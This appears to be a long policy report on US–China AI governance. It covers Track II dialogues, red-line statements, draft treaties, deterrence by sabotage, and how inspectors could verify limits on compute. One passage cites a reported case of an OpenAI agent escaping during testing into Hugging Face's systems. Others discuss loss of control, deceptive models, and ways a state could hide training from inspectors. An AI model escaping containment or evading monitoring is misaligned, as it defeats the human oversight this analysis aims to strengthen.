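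The London meeting of April 2026 focused more on human attackers than on rogue systems. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories expected that within a year people with very few resources could carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They asked the leading AI jurisdictions to share information about threats and develop their own capacity to test models. They also proposed that governments and developers set thresholds that trigger testing and delay a release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

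A compact between governments would be a treaty, whereas one between a government and its companies would be domestic law or a contract. The Chinese version uses a phrase closer to "legal contract", which leaves it unclear which kind was meant. On the weaker reading, London proposed parallel restraint with some consultation. The two versions also differ on what is at risk, which is trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These figures don't affect the classification, but the discrepancy is a reason to read both versions of any joint text.

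### Talks on national security and the digital economy

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) reports that they had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The participants met in neutral countries and for years published little.

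Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva talks, described an agreement that humans must keep control of "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Under the same agreement, weapons that use AI should be under appropriate human oversight or control and should comply with the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. Each government would apply these principles to its own forces, with no penalty for violations and no role for other states, so this too is parallel restraint.

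The two teams also began a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each country's own agencies had published, so that an American who proposed a limit on autonomous weapons would know what a Chinese official understood the terms to cover. They did not try to write common definitions, because these might have been too vague to use.

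A separate dialogue on the digital economy had the same problem with the word "safety", because the Chinese term *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Its eighth round took place in Beijing in October 2025, the same week Trump and Xi met in Busan. The *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) proposes that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. It also recommends that the two governments "jointly promote" red lines at the United Nations and elsewhere, and "invite" countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

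The proposal is for a consultation hosted by Washington and Beijing. If they send the invitations, they choose the participants, but nobody would have to follow the discussion's conclusions.

### The agendas of 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 prompted a series of articles on what the two governments should discuss. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, proposed building on the Biden–Xi affirmation about nuclear weapons. He wrote that the two governments could persuade "other nuclear powers", among them Britain, France and Russia, to accept the principle and then take it to the United Nations. They could also extend it to other strategic weapons and identify the steps in a nuclear decision at which AI creates risks. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

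Britain and France had already made a broader promise in 2022, so their signatures on the Biden–Xi wording would add little. Russia's signature would add more. So would those of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which Sun does not mention.

Sun insists that such cooperation is not meant to build "any form of a 'G2' model". In *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, Sun expects neither Washington nor Beijing to endorse a formal G2, but thinks that if the two shaped principles for AI and nuclear weapons with other nuclear states, they would "in practice" become "joint agenda-setters". Setting the agenda would give them real but limited power, because other nuclear states could amend or reject their proposals, much as non-nuclear states changed the superpowers' draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

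Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. As summarised, the essay makes the largest claim for the two powers, arguing that only China and the United States have the "capacity, resources, and convening power" to drive the international community towards an effective framework. The summary gives no decision rule or penalty, although driving other states towards a framework sounds like the work of a directorate. The two powers could also lead other states to a negotiation without deciding its outcome for them.

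In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, Xiao Junyong (2026), a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also wanted the two countries to "jointly shape the governance framework for the age of AI". He suggested that each recognise the other's standards, and that both work towards a ban on combining nuclear weapons with autonomous systems. If they negotiated safety thresholds at regular meetings and kept to them, they would form a concert. He did not explain how they would reach a decision, or whether anyone else would have to accept the framework.

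Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai was more wary of a two-country partnership. In the newsletter's summary, she argued that the technologically strongest states should not run AI governance as a "closed club", and that developing countries need a part in it. She also wanted reciprocity, and wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. She had reason to worry, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke during the same summit of putting American best practices and values into AI and wanting to "roll those out to the world".

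In September 2026, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, set out the most practical agenda in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026). She proposed that government agencies name emergency contact points for AI incidents and that a joint technical working group meet regularly. She cited a reported case in which an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models, and a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. She also described an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand such failures work mainly in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to respond. A contact point would therefore be of little use unless its staff could quickly reach the right engineers.

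The China Daily report *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) quotes scholars in the United States who expressed similar views. Zhiqun Zhu of Bucknell University said the two biggest technological powers "should take the leadership" in developing international protocols. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two countries could reduce shared risks without broad trust or strategic alignment. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state and chooses whom it quotes, so the article is poor evidence of what American scholars generally think.

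The table applies the three questions to the main texts.

| Text | Who decides | What happens to a violator | What third states may do | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Ditchley, 2023 | Each state's own regulators | "Immediate termination" of the system | Regulate in the same way | Parallel restraint |
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Each state's regulators, under "globally aligned requirements" | Loss of "access to global markets" | Meet the standards or lose markets | Open regime, if every state can help write the standards |
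| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | National authorities, through "an international body" | "Penalty mechanisms", such as loss of market access | Join through their own authorities | Open regime |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, 2025 | States, with a coordinating body | Unspecified | Join, as far as the summary shows | Open regime in outline |
| IDAIS, London, 2026 | Each jurisdiction, under a "legal compact" with unspecified parties | Delay of a model's release | As they like | Parallel restraint with consultation |
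| Brookings–Tsinghua, 2024 | Each state alone | Unspecified | As they like | Parallel restraint |
| Digital economy dialogue, 2025 | Each state alone, after talks | Unspecified | Join discussions if the two "invite" them | Consultation |
| Sun, on the nuclear principle | Each nuclear state for itself | Unspecified | Adopt the principle if they wish | Parallel restraint |
| Sun, on "joint agenda-setters" | Each state, after the two have shaped the agenda | Unspecified | Take part, amend or refuse | Consultation |
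| CICIR | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified, though the two would lead them | None of the seven, for lack of detail |
| Xiao Junyong | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Consultation; a concert if the two agreed on thresholds |
| Cai | Each state, on terms of "reciprocity" | Unspecified | Take part | Consultation |
| Xiao Qian | Each state alone, after exchanging information | Unspecified | As they like | Consultation |

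### A duty for every state, or for two

The scientists who met at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice did not name the United States or China in their statements. They argued that an AI system that escaped human control could harm people anywhere, so every government had a reason to prevent this and a claim to be consulted. The foreign-policy specialists base their argument on which countries are able to act. Sun says the two countries' responsibilities "arise from" their "respective capabilities", and that no framework can work without them.

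The contrast was weaker in London, where the scientists wrote that leading AI jurisdictions "have a particular responsibility for coordination" and named the United States and China. The change probably reflects the statement's concern with criminal use of frontier models. The signatories feared this would happen within a year, which left little time to create a worldwide institution, and the two countries already had most of the developers who could delay a release. The signatories also gave the same responsibility to other places with significant capacity to develop, use or test AI, which would include Britain and Singapore.

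If the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, other states may complain when the two fail to do so, but the responsibility gives the two no authority to impose what they agree on others. Scientists who addressed all states equally proposed the heaviest penalty in the table, exclusion from markets, while the specialists who give the two powers a special role proposed no penalties.

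### What a signature is worth

These statements bind nobody, including the signatories' employers. The policy database AGORA lists the Beijing and Venice statements as "enacted", but only the dialogue had adopted them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, regards this lack of commitment as the advantage of such dialogues. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he said that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject, but they can take what they find useful from the experts' work and ignore the rest.

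Company signatures are no firmer. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement, which included a red line on cyberattacks. In 2026 the company, by then called Z.ai, offered the open-weight model used to turn Firefox fixes into attacks. This did not necessarily cross that red line, which covers attacks that an AI system carries out autonomously and that cause serious losses. But the company can no longer prevent anyone from using the model that way. On the American side, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but the lists for the first four meetings include nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

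Chinese signatures are probably better evidence of Beijing's views than American ones are of Washington's. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute of a state research academy, signed in Shanghai. People in such positions are unlikely to endorse a text that their government strongly opposes, so their names suggest that Beijing could tolerate the ideas. American academics often contradict their government with few consequences, so Russell's signature is mainly evidence of his own views.

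Agreement between the dialogues is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same people and institutions are involved. The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles foundation, helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and co-hosted the Venice meeting. Fu, who signed three of the scientists' statements, also founded CISS. Concordia AI reports on the dialogues, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Similar recommendations from these groups may reflect the views of one circle of like-minded people rather than several independent judgements.

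### Whether any of it reached governments

There is good evidence that an earlier group of scientists had influence. In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists made an unusual proposal to use sealed, unmanned seismic stations to detect secret nuclear tests. In December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept three such stations on Soviet territory. The governments still could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

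No proposal in the AI texts has left such a clear record, though human control of nuclear weapons comes closest. Brookings published the experts' shared understanding in spring 2024, and Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same principle that November. The experts had worked discreetly, partly to help their governments gain the confidence to talk directly. But Washington had already made its own promise in 2022 and did not need the experts to suggest it. Beijing changed its position, and Concordia AI credits the official talks in Geneva for the result. The unofficial talks may have shown Chinese officials that the promise was harmless, but no public evidence confirms this.

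Another phrase in the 2024 affirmation has a more obvious source. The leaders agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Thirteen months earlier, in its Global AI Governance Initiative, China's government had asked all countries, especially major powers, to take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. Officials could have taken the wording from that government document.

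For other ideas, the dates rule out the dialogues as the original source. The Ditchley signatories called for shutdown procedures in October 2023, but China's ambassador Zhang Jun had told the UN Security Council that July that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", a remark collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). On October 18, 2023, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks for AI to be more controllable and warns of misuse by terrorists. The Ditchley meeting opened the same day, according to a note in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The call for registration above a compute threshold, made in Beijing in March 2024, came after Biden had ordered American companies in October 2023 to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in 2025.

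Chinese leaders have since mentioned human control more often. WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), issued at the July conference in Shanghai, says that AI must always remain "under human control". In his speech there, Xi referred publicly to the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford University project, found no earlier public reference by him to that risk. The scientists had been warning of it for almost three years, some of them in meetings with senior officials. But DigiChina doubts that Xi meant the same thing as the scientists. A party journal had just described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI, which is a different concern from a model that deceives its developers.

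The scientists who signed the London statement warned about non-state groups in mid-April 2026, and in May Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from such groups. The scientists and Bessent were probably both reacting to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos on April 7, ten days before the London meeting began.

The dialogues' influence on the incident channel is harder to judge. Xiao Qian recommended AI emergency contact points in an article on September 3, 2026, and the governments agreed on a channel about three weeks later. That is very little time for an article to lead to an agreement, and she may have known what officials were already considering. The idea was also common by then. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting in 2024, and CISS and Concordia AI had helped run a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in July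 2025. Governments had also used hotlines for sixty years, so officials could easily have thought of the channel on their own.

The strongest match is with a Chinese laboratory rather than a ministry. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing severe risks. According to its co-author, Concordia AI, the framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. These cover much of the Beijing list, and scientists from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory's director had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice group adopted early-warning thresholds, so the laboratory may also have influenced the dialogue. American companies' safety policies were also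 available as a model for the framework.

The state may support such work without having been persuaded by the scientists. The same month, an official confirmed that the government had supported the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers thought the government did this mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth.

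The organisers report in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after drafting them, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Officials can express enthusiasm at a private meeting without committing to anything. In Shanghai in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed three of the statements, met Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of 24 top leaders. The official summary does not specify which risks they discussed. The organisers' reports on the first four dialogues mention no similar session with American officials.

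Most of the dialogues' specific requests have not been met, so looking only at those that match later policy would also overestimate the dialogues' influence. Neither government requires laboratories to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as the Ditchley and Beijing signatories wanted. No one has to pass an international audit to sell AI abroad. A network of national AI safety institutes first met two months after the Venice meeting, but its members had announced it that May, before Venice, and China was not a member. In October 2025 the digital economy group asked for more technical experts on official delegations, but trade negotiators led the first round of the new AI dialogue eleven months later.

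## Arms-control proposals

The experts in the unofficial dialogues asked for audits and penalties but rarely specified who would carry them out. Arms-control proposals are more detailed, because limits do little unless someone checks compliance. Four of these proposals show the range. The mildest would begin with a conversation between the American and Chinese leaders. The strictest would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for training runs in every member country. A third relies on each side's ability to sabotage the other's projects, and a fourth on small bans that any country could accept.

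### Two leaders first, an agency later

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, Nixon's former negotiator, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, argued that the United States and China had a brief chance to agree on limits because only they could train the most advanced models. Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to meet in San Francisco the month after the article appeared. Each leader would explain how he judged the risks, what his government was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A Track II group that included scientists from both countries would advise them. Formal negotiations would come later, at first among countries with advanced AI programmes, and would aim to set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

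Kissinger and Allison based this order on the failure of grander plans. By their account, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed sharing the American atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain in a great-power "condominium". A committee under Dean Acheson turned this into a plan for a United Nations authority that would own all atomic weapons, which the Soviet Union rejected. Washington and Moscow later accepted much narrower limits on nuclear tests, missile launchers and missile defences, while keeping command of their own arsenals. Kissinger and Allison expected an AI pause, ban or global regulator to fail as Acheson's plan had, because the leading states would have to give up sovereignty.

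Kissinger and Allison's first stage is therefore consultation. The later agency could be an open regime, or closer to a directorate if the countries with advanced programmes wrote rules for everyone else. ASPI's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a commentary from an Australian research institute, describes the article as a call for Washington and Beijing to establish and lead a new regime. That goes further than the article itself, which proposes that the two leaders talk first but gives them no power over other states.

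ASPI proposes extending the Australia Group, whose members harmonise their export controls on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. The controls would also cover AI tools that could help someone make such weapons. China is not a member, so this suppliers' club would operate without Beijing.

Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to form a working group, but three years later no formal negotiations on a framework have begun. One reason is a difficulty described in *The Path to AI Arms Control*: a rival can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI happens in laboratories and in people's heads.

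### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that centres on AI chips, which inspectors can count. The treaty would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, think this could take decades.

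The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Above 10^23, when training an existing model further | Prohibited |

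The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a wide safety margin, because nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Every positive decision would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's actions. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years. The director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

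Any member state could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and meanwhile officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

Scher and colleagues modelled the MIRI draft treaty's surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed the decision rule. Under that convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The treaty's main tool against secret sites would therefore depend on the suspected country's consent, although a refusal would alarm the other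 side and each government would still have its own spies and satellites.

Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the treaty. They could also impose sanctions and visa bans, and eventually act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues consider these measures necessary because, even if the US and China both paused, a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

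The treaty creates a condominium over training runs between its two founders, because neither can approve a run without the other. For everyone else, including the states that join, it creates a directorate. If the Netherlands joined, the Dutch company ASML could not sell a chipmaking machine to Japan unless Washington and Beijing both agreed. A French company would need American and Chinese approval for a training run of 10^23 operations, while France would have no say over American runs.

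An earlier draft treaty shows that a halt does not require two powers at the top. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also wanted a moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, reports that all the treaty's member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. If those states had equal votes, the regime would be open.

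### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They argue that rivals will hold back without a treaty, because if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, the others will sabotage its project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI powers.

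For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the project in time and be able to stop it. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds before anyone can sabotage it, B the benefit of success, and L the loss if sabotage comes first. A government that only weighs these amounts will try when

p > L / (B + L).

If success is worth four times as much as the loss from sabotage, the government will attempt the project once its chance of success exceeds 20%. To deter it, rivals must be able to stop at least four attempts in five. Deterrence weakens as training needs fewer chips, because projects can then be faster or better hidden and so are more likely to succeed.

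The threshold for an attack is also unclear, because an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" is much harder to recognise than a missile launch. The phrase could mean one enormous training run, or the ordinary research of a company with a lead of several months. Beijing might therefore attack a project that Washington considered routine.

This is mutual deterrence with no joint management. The second part of the strategy, non-proliferation, would keep weaponizable AI away from "rogue actors". Each government could do this alone, as parallel restraint, by tracking chips, guarding model files against theft and requiring safeguards in its companies' models. If the two agreed on these measures at regular meetings, they would be acting as a concert.

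How much other states would lose depends on who counts as rogue. They would lose little if the term covered only terrorists and criminals. If it covered North Korea, the two powers would be deciding what another state may have, and if it covered any country without a frontier laboratory, they would be a directorate. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states compete by strengthening their economies and armed forces with AI, which requires no cooperation.

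The two cooperative-sounding parts partly conflict. A government that protects its data centres against theft also protects them against sabotage, and successful protection would remove the threat of sabotage that deterrence depends on.

### Small bans, then verification, then alerts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, briefed the UN Security Council by video on September 23, 2026. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei told the Council that AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. He warned of two main dangers: misuse by people such as bioterrorists, and models that their developers cannot control.

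*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes three steps proposed by Amodei. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Amodei gave the United States and China no special vote, so the first two steps suggest an open regime and the last suggests consultation.

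The first step, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, would be easy but might add little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits its members from making these weapons by any method. A new ban would add something only if it created other duties, such as a duty for governments to make developers test whether a model helps people produce dangerous pathogens.

The convention also shows the risk of signing a ban before agreeing on how to verify it. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining. Negotiators tried for years to add a system of checks, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Governments could likewise sign an easy ban on AI-made weapons and never add checks.

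The steps Roytburg lists include no limit on training, although Amodei does want development to slow down. In an earlier essay, he had argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped, and that nobody had a way to make them stop. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) followed in November with principles for AI legislation and a list of voluntary actions by Anthropic. If each country passed its own law based on such principles, the result would be parallel restraint.

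Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. This objection applies more strongly to voluntary promises by companies than to the steps Amodei proposed at the UN, under which governments would do the checking. Even so, Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification.

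At the same meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. That week, the US government proposed a warning system to China, and this became the two-country incident channel. A worldwide version looks unlikely for now. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The table applies the three questions to the four designs, with separate rows where their parts differ.

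| Design | Who decides | What happens to a violator | What third states may do | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison, talks | Each state alone, after talks | Unspecified | As they like | Consultation |
| Kissinger and Allison, agency | Unspecified, though states with advanced AI negotiate first | Unspecified | Unspecified | Open regime, if all can join on equal terms |
| Scher and colleagues, between the founders | The United States and China together | The technical body halts the run; the Council cannot punish a founder that objects | See next row | Condominium |
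| Scher and colleagues, for other states | The United States and China | Loss of chips, sanctions, then disruption | Obey or pay a price | Directorate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, deterrence | Each state alone | A rival sabotages the project | As they like, under the same threat | Mutual deterrence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, non-proliferation | Each state, perhaps after consulting | Unspecified | As they like, unless the powers call them rogue | Parallel restraint; a concert if the powers agree on measures |
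| Amodei, bans and verification | The states that accept them | Unspecified | Join | Open regime |
| Amodei, alerts | Each state alone, after a warning | Unspecified | Join | Consultation |

### How inspectors would check

Verifying a limit on AI training requires inspectors to find the chips, monitor them, determine what they are computing and detect any they have missed. In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and co-authors described six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and his co-authors also warned that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

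**Registering chips.** Under the MIRI draft, members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Each government would submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a government could not hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

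New chips are easier to register than old ones because few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that such chips require. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. China's chip industry is smaller but growing, and would need the same monitoring.

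Finding the chips already in use is harder. Intelligence agencies can spot a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents by its size and power consumption, and can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. The total number of chips is also uncertain, because estimates of how many were smuggled into China through 2025 differ more than fivefold.

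Inspectors at a declared data centre could use cameras, seals and measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic. Nuclear inspections already use similar methods. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

Inspectors can tell from power consumption that chips are busy, but not what they are doing. A company may legitimately run an existing model for millions of users on the same chips that could train a new one. With 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a model did, so inspectors could restrict training by allowing only slow cables between chips. A developer that learned to train over slow connections would get around this restriction, so the MIRI draft restricts research into such methods.

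Armies and intelligence agencies will not want foreigners in their data centres. A 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty dealt with a similar problem by keeping inspectors outside a missile factory but letting them weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles as they left. Measurements from outside a data centre give much less certainty, because a prohibited model can leave through a cable. The draft allows more automatic monitoring and fewer visits at sensitive sites. This may be necessary to get both militaries to agree, but it would leave the weakest checks where a government would be most likely to cheat.

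Before a training run in the monitored range, a developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. Developers regularly save the model's parameters during training. Inspectors could take two consecutive saved versions, repeat the training between them with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the later version.

They would not have to repeat everything. Suppose that a run has 1,000 such stretches and the developer has falsified 5% of them. If inspectors repeat n stretches at random, the chance of finding at least one false one is about

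1 − 0.95^n.

Forty-five stretches give a 90% chance of catching the developer, for less than 5% of the original computation.

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the two results may not match exactly even when the developer is honest. Inspectors would have to accept small differences without letting developers use them to hide cheating. They would also need computers that Washington and Beijing both trusted, since neither would hand its best code to the other. The method checks only the work that a developer has declared, so inspectors could rule out a second, secret run on the same chips only if the declared jobs accounted for all the time the chips were working.

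**Protecting whistleblowers.** An engineer may know about a secret data centre that satellites cannot detect. The MIRI draft would ban retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel secrecy agreements that prevented them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. A large secret project would have to recruit some of them, and one of those recruits might report it.

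The draft protects informants' identities, but it also requires the technical body to give Washington and Beijing everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden site in China, the body would have to withhold the engineer's name from the Chinese government under one clause and send it the full report under another. The draft would need to specify which clause prevails before informants could reasonably rely on the system.

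Security features on the chips could eventually replace some of the visits. They might report a chip's activity or let an outside authority switch it off. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and less secure ones only months. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since those estimates appeared in 2024.

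| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registering new chips | Serial numbers, sales records and a small number of factories | Access to the factories, and an agreed definition of an AI chip |
| Finding existing chips | Ways to locate sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents | A reliable way to find small sites |
| Inspecting data centres | Cameras, seals, power meters and experienced inspectorates | Access that protects military and commercial secrets |
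| Checking training records | Saved versions of models, and methods for repeating parts of a run | Computers that both sides trust, and an agreed margin of error |
| Security features on chips | Weaker versions that engineers could build within months | Versions that a capable state cannot defeat |
| Whistleblowers | Asylum laws and confidential reporting lines | Protection from the informant's own government |

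Washington and Beijing could start counting chips and monitoring large data centres quite soon if they wanted to, but they could not yet be confident that they had found all the chips or knew what the chips were computing.

### Hidden training and falling compute needs

A state could break the draft treaty with a data centre that its rivals might never find. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. A thousand would take a month, and a hundred about ten months. A site with 1,000 chips uses roughly as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, a load that a factory could easily conceal.

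A cheater who broke the limit would still be far from building a superintelligence. The same 1,000 chips would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Setting the limit far below the frontier makes the MIRI draft very restrictive, but it also makes small-scale cheating less dangerous because it leaves time for other evidence to appear, such as unusual purchases or missing researchers.

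Improvements in training methods would gradually use up that margin. The largest cluster that could stay outside monitored sites, 16 H100s, would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations under favourable conditions. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year, then after t years the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in

730 / 3^t days.

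That is 81 days after two years and nine days after four. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

One answer is to lower the limit regularly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* treats training compute as an initial filter for models that may be dangerous, and notes that proposals generally expect to revise their thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, though, Washington and Beijing must both agree to any lasting change. A government that was quietly benefiting from better methods could veto the revision, leaving in place a limit that protects people less each year.

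Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. This is the most intrusive part of their plan and the hardest to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new method.

The plan also assumes that people do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models probably could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption looks out of date now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code. If so, inspectors would have to check what existing models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder than checking for training alone.

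A government might not need to cheat on a treaty if it could leave. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, notes that the United States withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. If an AI treaty collapsed, its members would still have their chips and could resume training immediately. The MIRI draft would let the Council cap chip production so that nobody could build up a large reserve. Destroying existing chips would give more warning, perhaps a decade or more, but people would lose current AI services, so Scher and colleagues decided against it.

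Some critics doubt that the two governments would sign an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) criticise the American defence strategy for claiming that China could accept a peace on terms favourable to Americans, since Washington cannot decide for China what is acceptable. The blog post *artificial intelligence arms control*, by a co-author of Dodge's, adds that a great power will need its own advanced AI for its economy and armed forces.

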